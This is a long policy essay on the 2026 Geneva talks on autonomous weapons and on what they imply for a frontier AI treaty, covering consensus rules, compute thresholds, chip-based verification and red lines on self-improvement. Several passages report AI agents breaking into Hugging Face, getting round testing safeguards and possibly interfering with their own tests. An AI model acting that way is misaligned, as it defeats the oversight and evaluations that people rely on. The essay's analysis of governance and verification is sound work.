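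The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, a month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Russia did most of the open blocking, so these governments avoided much of the blame.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's midweek count. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77% of the membership, more than the two-thirds that many UN treaty conferences require. But some were firmer than others. During the talks, WGCU listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Politico, however, reported that France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international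 instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Magnus Løvold followed the text from draft to draft. He works for Lex International, which promotes a treaty, and he got some details from hallway conversations, but his order of events matches the shorter news reports. Early in the week, he writes, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The table shows how the wording changed, according to his account.

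| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
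| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

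Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to NPR. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under the law of war and report in 2028, and it may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Russia refused the word "negotiate", although ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to open formal negotiations.

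Losing that word may not matter much in practice, because delegates can bargain over a text whatever the mandate calls it. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably worse, because that phrase would have required the experts to produce limits on weapons, and without it a handbook of good practice would be enough. Russia, a party to the CCW, objected to the phrase even though the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

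### Verdicts on the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, thought the result showed that diplomacy could work even in a divided world.

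The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It still urged governments to find a way to act on the committee vote by 163 states. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay put "civilians and humanity at risk".

Max Tegmark gave the harshest assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement", complained that states had decided it was enough to talk "for the 14th year", and asked frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard".

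The text is consistent with both Nakamitsu's and Tegmark's descriptions, because it keeps a treaty possible without requiring anyone to agree to one. Supporters of a treaty gained a request for an instrument in two years, whereas in 2023 the parties had asked the experts only for elements of one. But the mandate also lets the United States keep working on voluntary guidelines, as it had wanted, on a shorter timetable.

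Tegmark's claim that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians" was less well supported. The Los Angeles Times reported activists' claims that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been deployed in some instances, but not widely. NPR described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control.

In its statement, the ICRC also made an argument that would once have come from people worried about superintelligence. According to ABC Color, the organisation said there was no time to lose because AI systems were showing they could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The evidence comes mostly from software agents, not weapons, but it gives a humanitarian organisation a reason to worry about autonomous weapons that does not depend on the law of war or human dignity. FLI has used the same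 reason for years.

### Why the talks move so slowly

Under consensus, the chance of agreement falls quickly as the number of doubtful states grows. Suppose ten military powers have doubts about a text, and each is 90% likely to let it through. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them blocks it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Drafters could raise that to about 82% by weakening the text until each power was 98% likely to let it through. Governments watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and these numbers are only an illustration, but drafters still have an incentive to weaken the text.

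Failed talks also hurt one side more than the other. At two in the morning on the last night, Brazil and Austria preferred a weak mandate to none. Russia was content with none, because without new rules it could build what it liked. It had no reason to offer anything in return for the majority's concessions, each of which made the text better for Russia.

The states that develop autonomous weapons also take part in the negotiations, and they have more to protect each year. In 2018, an army that gave up anti-personnel autonomous weapons would have given up a plan, but by 2026 it might have had a command, a budget and suppliers to defend. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, was right that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but some of the governments in the talks were contributing to this by speeding up weapons development and delaying negotiations.

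Delegates can also reopen old questions, because nothing they agreed on earlier binds them until an instrument exists. In March 2026, twelve years after the first meeting, the United States still opposed the term "human control". On the Thursday of the review conference, delegates were debating whether a protocol should create new law or mainly "clarify" and "codify" existing law, a question almost as old as the talks.

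The new mandate also gives states further chances to block an instrument. The experts must agree on the text by consensus, and the parties must then agree, again by consensus, to adopt it as a protocol. After that, each state would decide for itself whether to join.

### Deciding by vote

A treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join it, but when negotiations require consensus, that state can also stop the others from making rules for themselves. Supporters of a frontier AI treaty therefore have good reason to avoid a consensus requirement.

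The Arms Trade Treaty, on exports of conventional weapons, is the clearest example of how governments can get around a consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

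Outvoting the objectors is a real option for autonomous weapons, because the 98 states that support a treaty include many that could buy or build cheap drones and would be limiting themselves. It is much less promising for frontier AI. The most likely objectors are the governments whose companies build the most capable systems, and a majority vote by other governments would not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou.

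A core agreement on frontier AI would need the consent of the United States and China under any decision rule. The rule would matter more for other countries and for later changes to the agreement. If the United States and China reached an understanding and took it to a body of 128 states that worked by consensus, a third country with no frontier developers could hold it up over an unrelated dispute.

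The voting rule would also matter for the technical limits, which would need frequent revision. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on refrigerants and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, parties that fail to reach consensus can tighten the schedule for chemicals already under control by a two-thirds majority (with separate majorities of rich and developing countries). The change then binds every party. A frontier AI treaty with no such provision would let one government block changes to a limit on computing power while the technology advanced. But the great powers might refuse to join a treaty that let others change their obligations by vote, and AI is worth far more to them than refrigerants were.

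### A treaty outside the CCW

Campaigners have gone outside the CCW before. When talks there produced only weak rules on landmines, sympathetic governments negotiated the 1997 ban outside the UN process, and they did the same for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The United States joined neither treaty, but according to WGCU, it stopped deploying landmines over time and cut its stockpiles. Infocom reported that after the November conference, some observers and former military officers wanted states to prepare for a separate process on autonomous weapons.

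A treaty on autonomous weapons would have some effect even if Russia, the United States and Israel did not join. Its members could not buy or use the prohibited weapons, and arms companies on their territory would lose customers. Lawyers and journalists would have an agreed standard for judging non-members.

The recent history of the landmine treaty is less encouraging. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, announced that they were leaving it. These democracies had accepted a humanitarian ban, but changed their minds when they thought they might have to fight a country outside it. They would face similar pressure to leave a ban on autonomous drones, perhaps more, since a small army can use machines to make up for a lack of soldiers.

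The best-documented intergovernmental proposal on frontier AI in 2026 already has the problem of missing powers, since neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September as a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that its 22 endorsers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and South Africa.

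In a non-binding statement, the 22 leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also suggested that UN members explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

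A government can endorse such a statement and still resist binding rules elsewhere. Turkey's leader endorsed the statement in September, and two months later, according to the diplomats, Turkey opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that Donald Trump, whose government did not endorse the statement, had vowed two days before it not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. FLI welcomed the call, but Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

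Countries without a frontier developer have an advantage that they lacked in the landmine negotiations, because some of them control essential parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, German companies supply the optics for those machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. The Netherlands and Germany both endorsed the September statement. In principle, a coalition of suppliers could make access to this equipment depend on safety rules, whereas no coalition controls the parts of a cheap drone.

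The suppliers would struggle to use this advantage against Washington. ASML's machines contain American components, so the United States can also restrict their sale, and the Netherlands and Germany depend on American protection. The suppliers could more easily support a limit that the United States had already accepted than force one on it.

Another option is to start with the two countries that matter most. The dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September needs no decision rule, because either side can walk away. It also excludes everyone else who would suffer from a catastrophe. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, in the week of the Geneva conference, that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI. Meanwhile, the American delegation in Geneva was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The American government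 seems more willing to accept a principle in conversation than in a legal text.

A forum for frontier AI would have to deal with systems that serve both civilian customers and armed forces, and no existing UN body has a mandate for that. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, but it limited both to non-military uses.

### Defining what to limit

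Governments can appear cooperative without giving anything up by proposing a narrow definition of the weapons to be banned. In 2022 China told the expert group that "unacceptable" autonomous weapons were lethal, operated without human intervention throughout their task, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately, and could learn and expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations. No army would want a weapon it could not switch off, so a ban limited to weapons with all of these features would prohibit almost nothing. A definition broad enough to include a ship's missile defence, however, would lead navies to oppose a ban.

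Autonomy is a function of a weapon rather than a part that an inspector can point to, so the experts had to define that function. The same drone may choose its own target one day and wait for a pilot's approval the next. Whoever writes the definition therefore also decides which existing arsenals are legal.

Regulators can use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a convenient proxy for frontier AI, but they have no such proxy for autonomous weapons. The Biden administration relied on this measure when it required reports above 10²⁶ operations. Companies know the number fairly accurately and can calculate it without a theory of intelligence or control.

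But the number becomes less informative as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the limit. A developer can also make an existing model more capable without a large new training run, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

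The 22 leaders referred instead to capability thresholds, which are closer to what people are worried about. A treaty might, for example, require governments to meet when a model could break into well-defended computer networks without help. Someone would then have to test models for that ability. According to the Jakarta Post, the leaders cited AI programs that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as in the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a model can interfere with its own tests, its developers could not treat a low score as proof that it is below the threshold.

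The leaders did not specify any thresholds, and the Geneva talks suggest that a negotiation would slow down over them. Each government would know which of its companies' models were close to a proposed threshold. A treaty could use a low computing threshold to decide which models need testing and a capability test to decide what happens to them. Using both would leave fewer gaps than either alone, but negotiators would have to agree on two definitions.

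### Checking compliance

The parties in Geneva never wrote rules that anyone could check, so verification did not become the main obstacle. Verification would have been hard, because a soldier could change a drone's software before an inspection and change it back afterwards. The CCW has no inspectorate, and its parties mostly report on themselves.

Humanitarian campaigners can tolerate some cheating more easily than people who fear superintelligence can. A ban on landmines is worth having even if a few governments cheat, because laying fewer mines may still prevent injuries. If a single secret project could produce a system that nobody can control, one undetected violation might defeat the purpose of a frontier AI treaty. Such a treaty therefore needs much better verification than the autonomous weapons agreement that states have failed to reach in Geneva.

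It would also have better material to work with. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40% of that capacity doing useful work. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs roughly 29,000 chips. Such a cluster uses tens of megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A drone that recognises people needs one small onboard computer.

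Inspectors could give each advanced chip an ID at the few factories that make them, then track it to a data centre whose owner has to account for it. They would also have few companies to inspect, because most developers can't afford the largest training runs. Tracking chips would be closer to nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors track uranium and plutonium, than to anything the CCW has attempted.

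Nuclear safeguards are only a partial model for monitoring AI chips. Uranium enriched beyond the permitted level is evidence of a violation, but a chip training a prohibited model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need tamper-proof equipment to record what the chips were doing, and companies and governments would be reluctant to let foreigners see those records. A developer could also split a training run across ten sites with 2,900 chips each, or use fewer chips for longer. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so inspectors would have to catch a violation before training finishes.

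Frontier AI's biggest advantage over autonomous weapons as the subject of a treaty is that compliance is easier to verify, but part of that advantage may not last. Verification gets harder every year as the number of chips in the world grows. If China builds its own chip supply chain, as American export controls encourage it to do, inspectors will also need access to Chinese factories.

### The precedent so far

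In 2020 Aguirre hoped that negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would give governments practice for what they would later have to do for general AI. After twelve years of talks, the major military powers have not accepted a binding limit on any autonomous weapon, so the precedent he hoped for does not exist.

Some of the practice may still be useful to officials who would staff a frontier AI negotiation. Diplomats from more than a hundred countries have learned to discuss what a machine decides and what a person decides, and they have an agreed, if weak, list of elements to work from. But Aguirre cared most about rivals learning to restrain themselves together, and at the talks governments have mainly practiced avoiding that.

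A frontier AI treaty could still succeed even though a treaty on autonomous weapons has failed. Autonomous weapons seemed an easy case in 2020, but they no longer do. A general who fields a drone swarm expects it to obey him and kill the enemy, whereas many of the people who build frontier AI say they might lose control of it. A government that believed them would have a selfish reason to want limits. Few governments seem to believe them enough so far, judging by which ones have declined to endorse even a non-binding call.

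The expert group has until 2028. Supporters of a weapons treaty may not wait, and if they take the subject to the General Assembly or a conference of their own, they could have a treaty text within a year or two. That would set a precedent for making rules without the leading military powers. Advocates of a frontier AI treaty could copy the procedure, but they would still need the United States and China to let inspectors into their data centres.

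## Carrying the ban campaign's methods over to frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The campaign against autonomous weapons has not won a treaty, but it persuaded governments to take up the subject. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) found that governments almost unanimously credited civil society with putting weapon autonomy on the UN's agenda. Since 2023, people who want limits on frontier AI have used many of the same methods, including open letters signed by eminent people and calls for red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that governments should prohibit.

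### A method borrowed from landmines

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. Landmine campaigners had figures from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies suggesting that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Campaigners against blinding lasers had hardly any victims to show, but everyone can imagine going blind.

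Autonomous weapons were much harder to stigmatize because they cause no characteristic injury and have no distinctive appearance. Rosert and Sauer added that stigma needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, which is hard to draw because autonomy comes in degrees. The name "killer robots" attracted the press but sounded like science fiction, which helped opponents call the talks premature.

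Rosert and Sauer repeated their advice to rely on human dignity. They also urged campaigners to seek a general duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, and to press for majority voting in Geneva. In 2020, 30 states supported a ban. By November 2026, 98 supported a binding instrument, a looser demand, so the borrowed method has done better with governments than readers of the study might have expected. It has not won over the main military powers. Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge that three cases cannot show which parts of a campaign matter most.

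The table breaks the method into six steps.

| Step | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Give the danger a shameful name | "Killer robots" caught on, but sounds like science fiction | "Superintelligence" is well known, but companies and the US government use it freely |
| Agree on one norm | Meaningful human control, with a ban on targeting people | Competing demands for a prohibition, a set of red lines or a slower pace |
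| Find credible witnesses | AI researchers, roboticists and a Nobel peace laureate | AI pioneers and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies |
| Build a coalition | 301 member organisations in 76 countries | Over 90 organisations have signed a call for red lines |
| Win champion states | 98 states support a treaty, without the main military powers | 22 leaders support a non-binding call, without the United States or China |
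| Publish a text | A draft that experts revised for years in Geneva | Researchers' draft agreements and proposals for US law, but no text under negotiation |

### Making superintelligence shameful

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has tried to get superintelligence banned, as campaigners did with landmines. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of its statement on 22 October 2025. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public clearly supports it. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

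The statement sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether the two conditions have been met. A government would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus, and whether a poll or a vote in parliament shows public support. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, a description that fits the conditions better than the word "prohibition".

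FLI also commissioned a poll to support its case. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans polled thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that number, since people who didn't support the status quo may have been undecided or wanted only mild rules. The 64% figure is closer to what he was claiming.

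Landmine campaigners published lists of governments that opposed a ban, which embarrassed some governments. Few people seem embarrassed about superintelligence. Several leading companies say openly that they want to build it, and Anthropic's stock market debut suggests that shame has not yet cost the industry much money. The Trump administration even uses "superintelligence" as its ordinary name for AI, so an official who hears of a ban on superintelligence may think it means a ban on AI in general.

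### A deadline without agreed lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* instead asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed it at the launch. By the end of July 2026, the signatories included over 300 people, 15 of them winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, and over 90 organisations.

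The organisers give ten examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them. The examples include AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that nobody can switch off, and handing nuclear launch authority to AI. Another is using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability. Advocates of frontier AI rules have thus adopted a version of the weapons campaigners' demand, though it is weaker than the ban on targeting people that Stop Killer Robots wants.

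Leaving the lines undefined made it easier for people who disagree with each other to sign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed, and so did PauseAI, which wants companies to stop developing more powerful systems. The disagreement would return once negotiators had to define a line, a step that delayed the Geneva talks for years.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would produce a clear list in July. The year could then end with a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or with ministers launching treaty talks themselves. In their account of progress by mid-2026, the organisers reported six workshops in five countries, contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and supportive remarks by politicians, but no new red line adopted by governments.

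The organisers report that participants at every workshop named the same six dangers, among them loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably already think some are needed, so this is weak evidence of what governments would accept. There was no sign of the agreement by early December 2026. In September, 22 leaders came closest by calling for control of frontier models, but they did not specify the thresholds.

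The organisers cite the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban as proof that middle powers and civil society can make binding rules without the largest military powers. Both treaties show this, but most of the countries likely to join an AI treaty first have no frontier models to restrict.

### Witnesses from disarmament and from the laboratories

Some of the signatories have worked on earlier weapons treaties. Beatrice Fihn, who signed the superintelligence statement, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when governments adopted the nuclear ban. The campaign won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. Ahmet Üzümcü, who signed the call for red lines, used to run the body that inspects chemical weapons. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed both. She belongs to The Elders, FLI's partner in the New York forum on autonomous weapons.

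The organisations behind the ban campaign have mostly kept their distance from the campaign on frontier AI. Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had not signed the call for red lines by July 2026. Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand, is one of the few peace groups that had. Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that FLI, for its part, was not officially part of the killer-robots campaign but fully shared its goals.

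This matters because Human Rights Watch and the ICRC act as gatekeepers in humanitarian arms control. In Rosert and Sauer's account, issues tended to reach negotiations only if these organizations adopted them. Frontier AI reached heads of government without their help, so campaigners may not need them to draw attention to it, but could still use their experience of turning attention into a treaty.

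FLI's coalition is politically broader. Signatories of the superintelligence statement include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But signing a statement takes little effort, while the landmine campaign had over a thousand organisations that kept working for years. FLI lists a policy project called "Promoting a Global AI Agreement", but its large 2026 campaign, the multimillion-dollar Protect What's Human, is about American federal and state rules.

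On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was unexpected from people who build the technology. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and within a week the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324.

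The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster than anyone could understand or control them.

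### Developers who ask for rules

In September 2026, leaders of two rival AI companies went further than the letter. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, then called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was taking over more of the work of building AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

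Amodei still thought that FLI's proposed pause of 2023 had made "little sense", because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about how a dangerous one would behave. He believed they could learn a great deal from current models, so extra time was now worth having. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, democracies would coordinate standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, they would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

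On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may develop its models. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it resembles FLI's 2018 pledge more than a treaty. Unlike the pledge, it carries a president's signature and would give an auditor something to check.

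Amodei followed with proposals for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he asked for laws on risk assessment, audits, evaluators, self-improvement and the general pace of development. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". People who signed the superintelligence statement want such a stop for one kind of AI, so the two groups can both call for slowing AI but want different rules.

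Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic had also released two frontier models earlier in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes.

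The developers' support makes it harder to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy, but it also gives them influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that racing is harmful but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the leaders shut out competitors. He also thought Amodei had ignored how officials might abuse the power to stop a model.

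Evidence supports some of this suspicion. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law while setting a high bar for the federal government to block a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. He also reports the complaint that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. But he credits the company with refusing the Pentagon's terms and supporting export controls at substantial cost.

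### The search for a champion

Rosert and Sauer name the governments that led each earlier ban: Sweden and France for blinding lasers, Canada for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights in the landmine negotiations, which finished in 14 months. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the Geneva convention after one failed conference, while the campaign against killer robots stayed for a decade.

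Norway, together with Finland, has again taken the lead on limiting frontier AI, but the United States and China, the two governments that could make a limit effective, have shown little interest in one. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given grounds for this criticism by asking China to cooperate on safety while wanting to keep chips from it.

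Blinding lasers may therefore be a better precedent for frontier AI than landmines. The ICRC held four expert meetings on the technical, medical and legal questions between 1989 and 1991 instead of shaming governments, and the United States went from opposing a ban to being one of its leading supporters. In return for its support, the United States secured a rule against only weapons designed to blind permanently, although France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war. A frontier AI rule that Washington supported would probably be narrow too.

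### Drafting one red line

A rule against AI that improves itself is a good test of the method, because scientists, employees and at least one chief executive all want some version of it. Suppose campaigners began with this draft:

*No AI system may improve itself without human approval.*

The sentence is short enough for a placard, but it is unclear. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and people approve the work. A manager could also sign one form in January authorising a model to redesign its successors all year, which would comply with the draft but defeat its purpose. The slogan about a human "in the loop" has the same weakness.

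A second draft could say what the person has to approve and add a delay:

*A developer may not let an AI system start a frontier training run, or change its method, until a named employee has reviewed the change. A new frontier model may not work on its successors for 60 days.*

The delay comes from Amodei's proposal. Anthropic bars each new model that advances the frontier from such work for 14 days, with an exception for safety research, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A simple calculation shows why the length matters. Assume that a company needs 60 days to build the first new model and that each model halves the time needed for the next. Without a delay, the building times are

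60 + 30 + 15 + 7.5 + …

which never add up to more than 120 days, so on paper the process runs out of control within four months. With a delay of *w* days after each model, the company finishes model number *n* after at most 120 + *w*(*n* − 1) days. In one year it could complete 18 models with a 14-day delay, five with a 60-day delay and three with a 90-day delay.

The halving is invented, and real training is also limited by chips and electricity. The calculation also assumes that only the newest model can build the next one. An older model that has finished its own delay could keep working in the meantime, which would weaken the rule. The exception for safety would weaken it too, because the same research can make a model both safer and easier to improve. The second draft is still clearer than the first, because an inspector could check a date and a signature.

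That inspector would have to be inside the company to detect a violation, because a landmine leaves a crater and often a victim, but a model that starts work on day 20 instead of day 60 leaves only computer records. Embedded evaluators could compare those records with the date training ended. OpenAI has also proposed a measure that outsiders could follow. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, it published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a sudden fall could reveal unusually fast progress. It would not show whether people or machines had done the work, and each company would be reporting on itself.

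The rule could also shift the burden of proof to developers. Chinese and Western scientists who met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety wrote in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that developers should have to show that their systems will not cross a red line. A developer without complete records would then be in breach, even if nobody could prove what its model had done.

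The red line on self-improvement has strong support among scientists and some among companies, but no known commitment from the American or Chinese government. A ban on weapons that target people is clearer, almost as hard to verify, and backed by far more governments. The self-improvement rule's advantage is that the companies that would have to obey it also say they are afraid of what happens without it. The second draft fits Rosert and Sauer's advice, since a duty to review each change and wait does not require anyone to agree where superintelligence begins.

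### Victims, benefits and speed

Landmine campaigners put the injured at the centre of their case. Loss of control over AI has no comparable victims so far. Amodei conceded that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, which made it easy to dismiss. FLI has begun to work on harms that have victims. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's government to protect families from AI companion apps, including training for crisis counsellors. Parents of a harmed child are powerful witnesses, but campaigners who rely on these cases may win only a rule on companion apps, which would not stop a company from automating its research.

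Unlike landmines, AI has large civilian benefits. Campaigners could show that armies lost little by giving up mines, whereas Amodei opens his case for caution with his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. FLI responds by opposing superintelligence while praising "AI tools" for medicine and science. The laser ban drew a similar line, prohibiting blinding weapons but letting armies keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. But engineers design a blinding laser to blind, while a general-purpose model may learn to find drugs and to design its successor in the same training run. A rule about what developers let the model do is therefore easier to write than one about which models may exist.

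The last difference is time. The international landmine campaign took five years, from 1992 to 1997, to get its treaty, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed as of December 2026. The red lines call gave governments 15 months, far less time than the landmine campaign took but still too long for someone who shares Amodei's fear about the next 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, so a delay might be worth winning even without a treaty. This gives advocates a reason to start with national law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the month Anthropic plans to begin training its next model.
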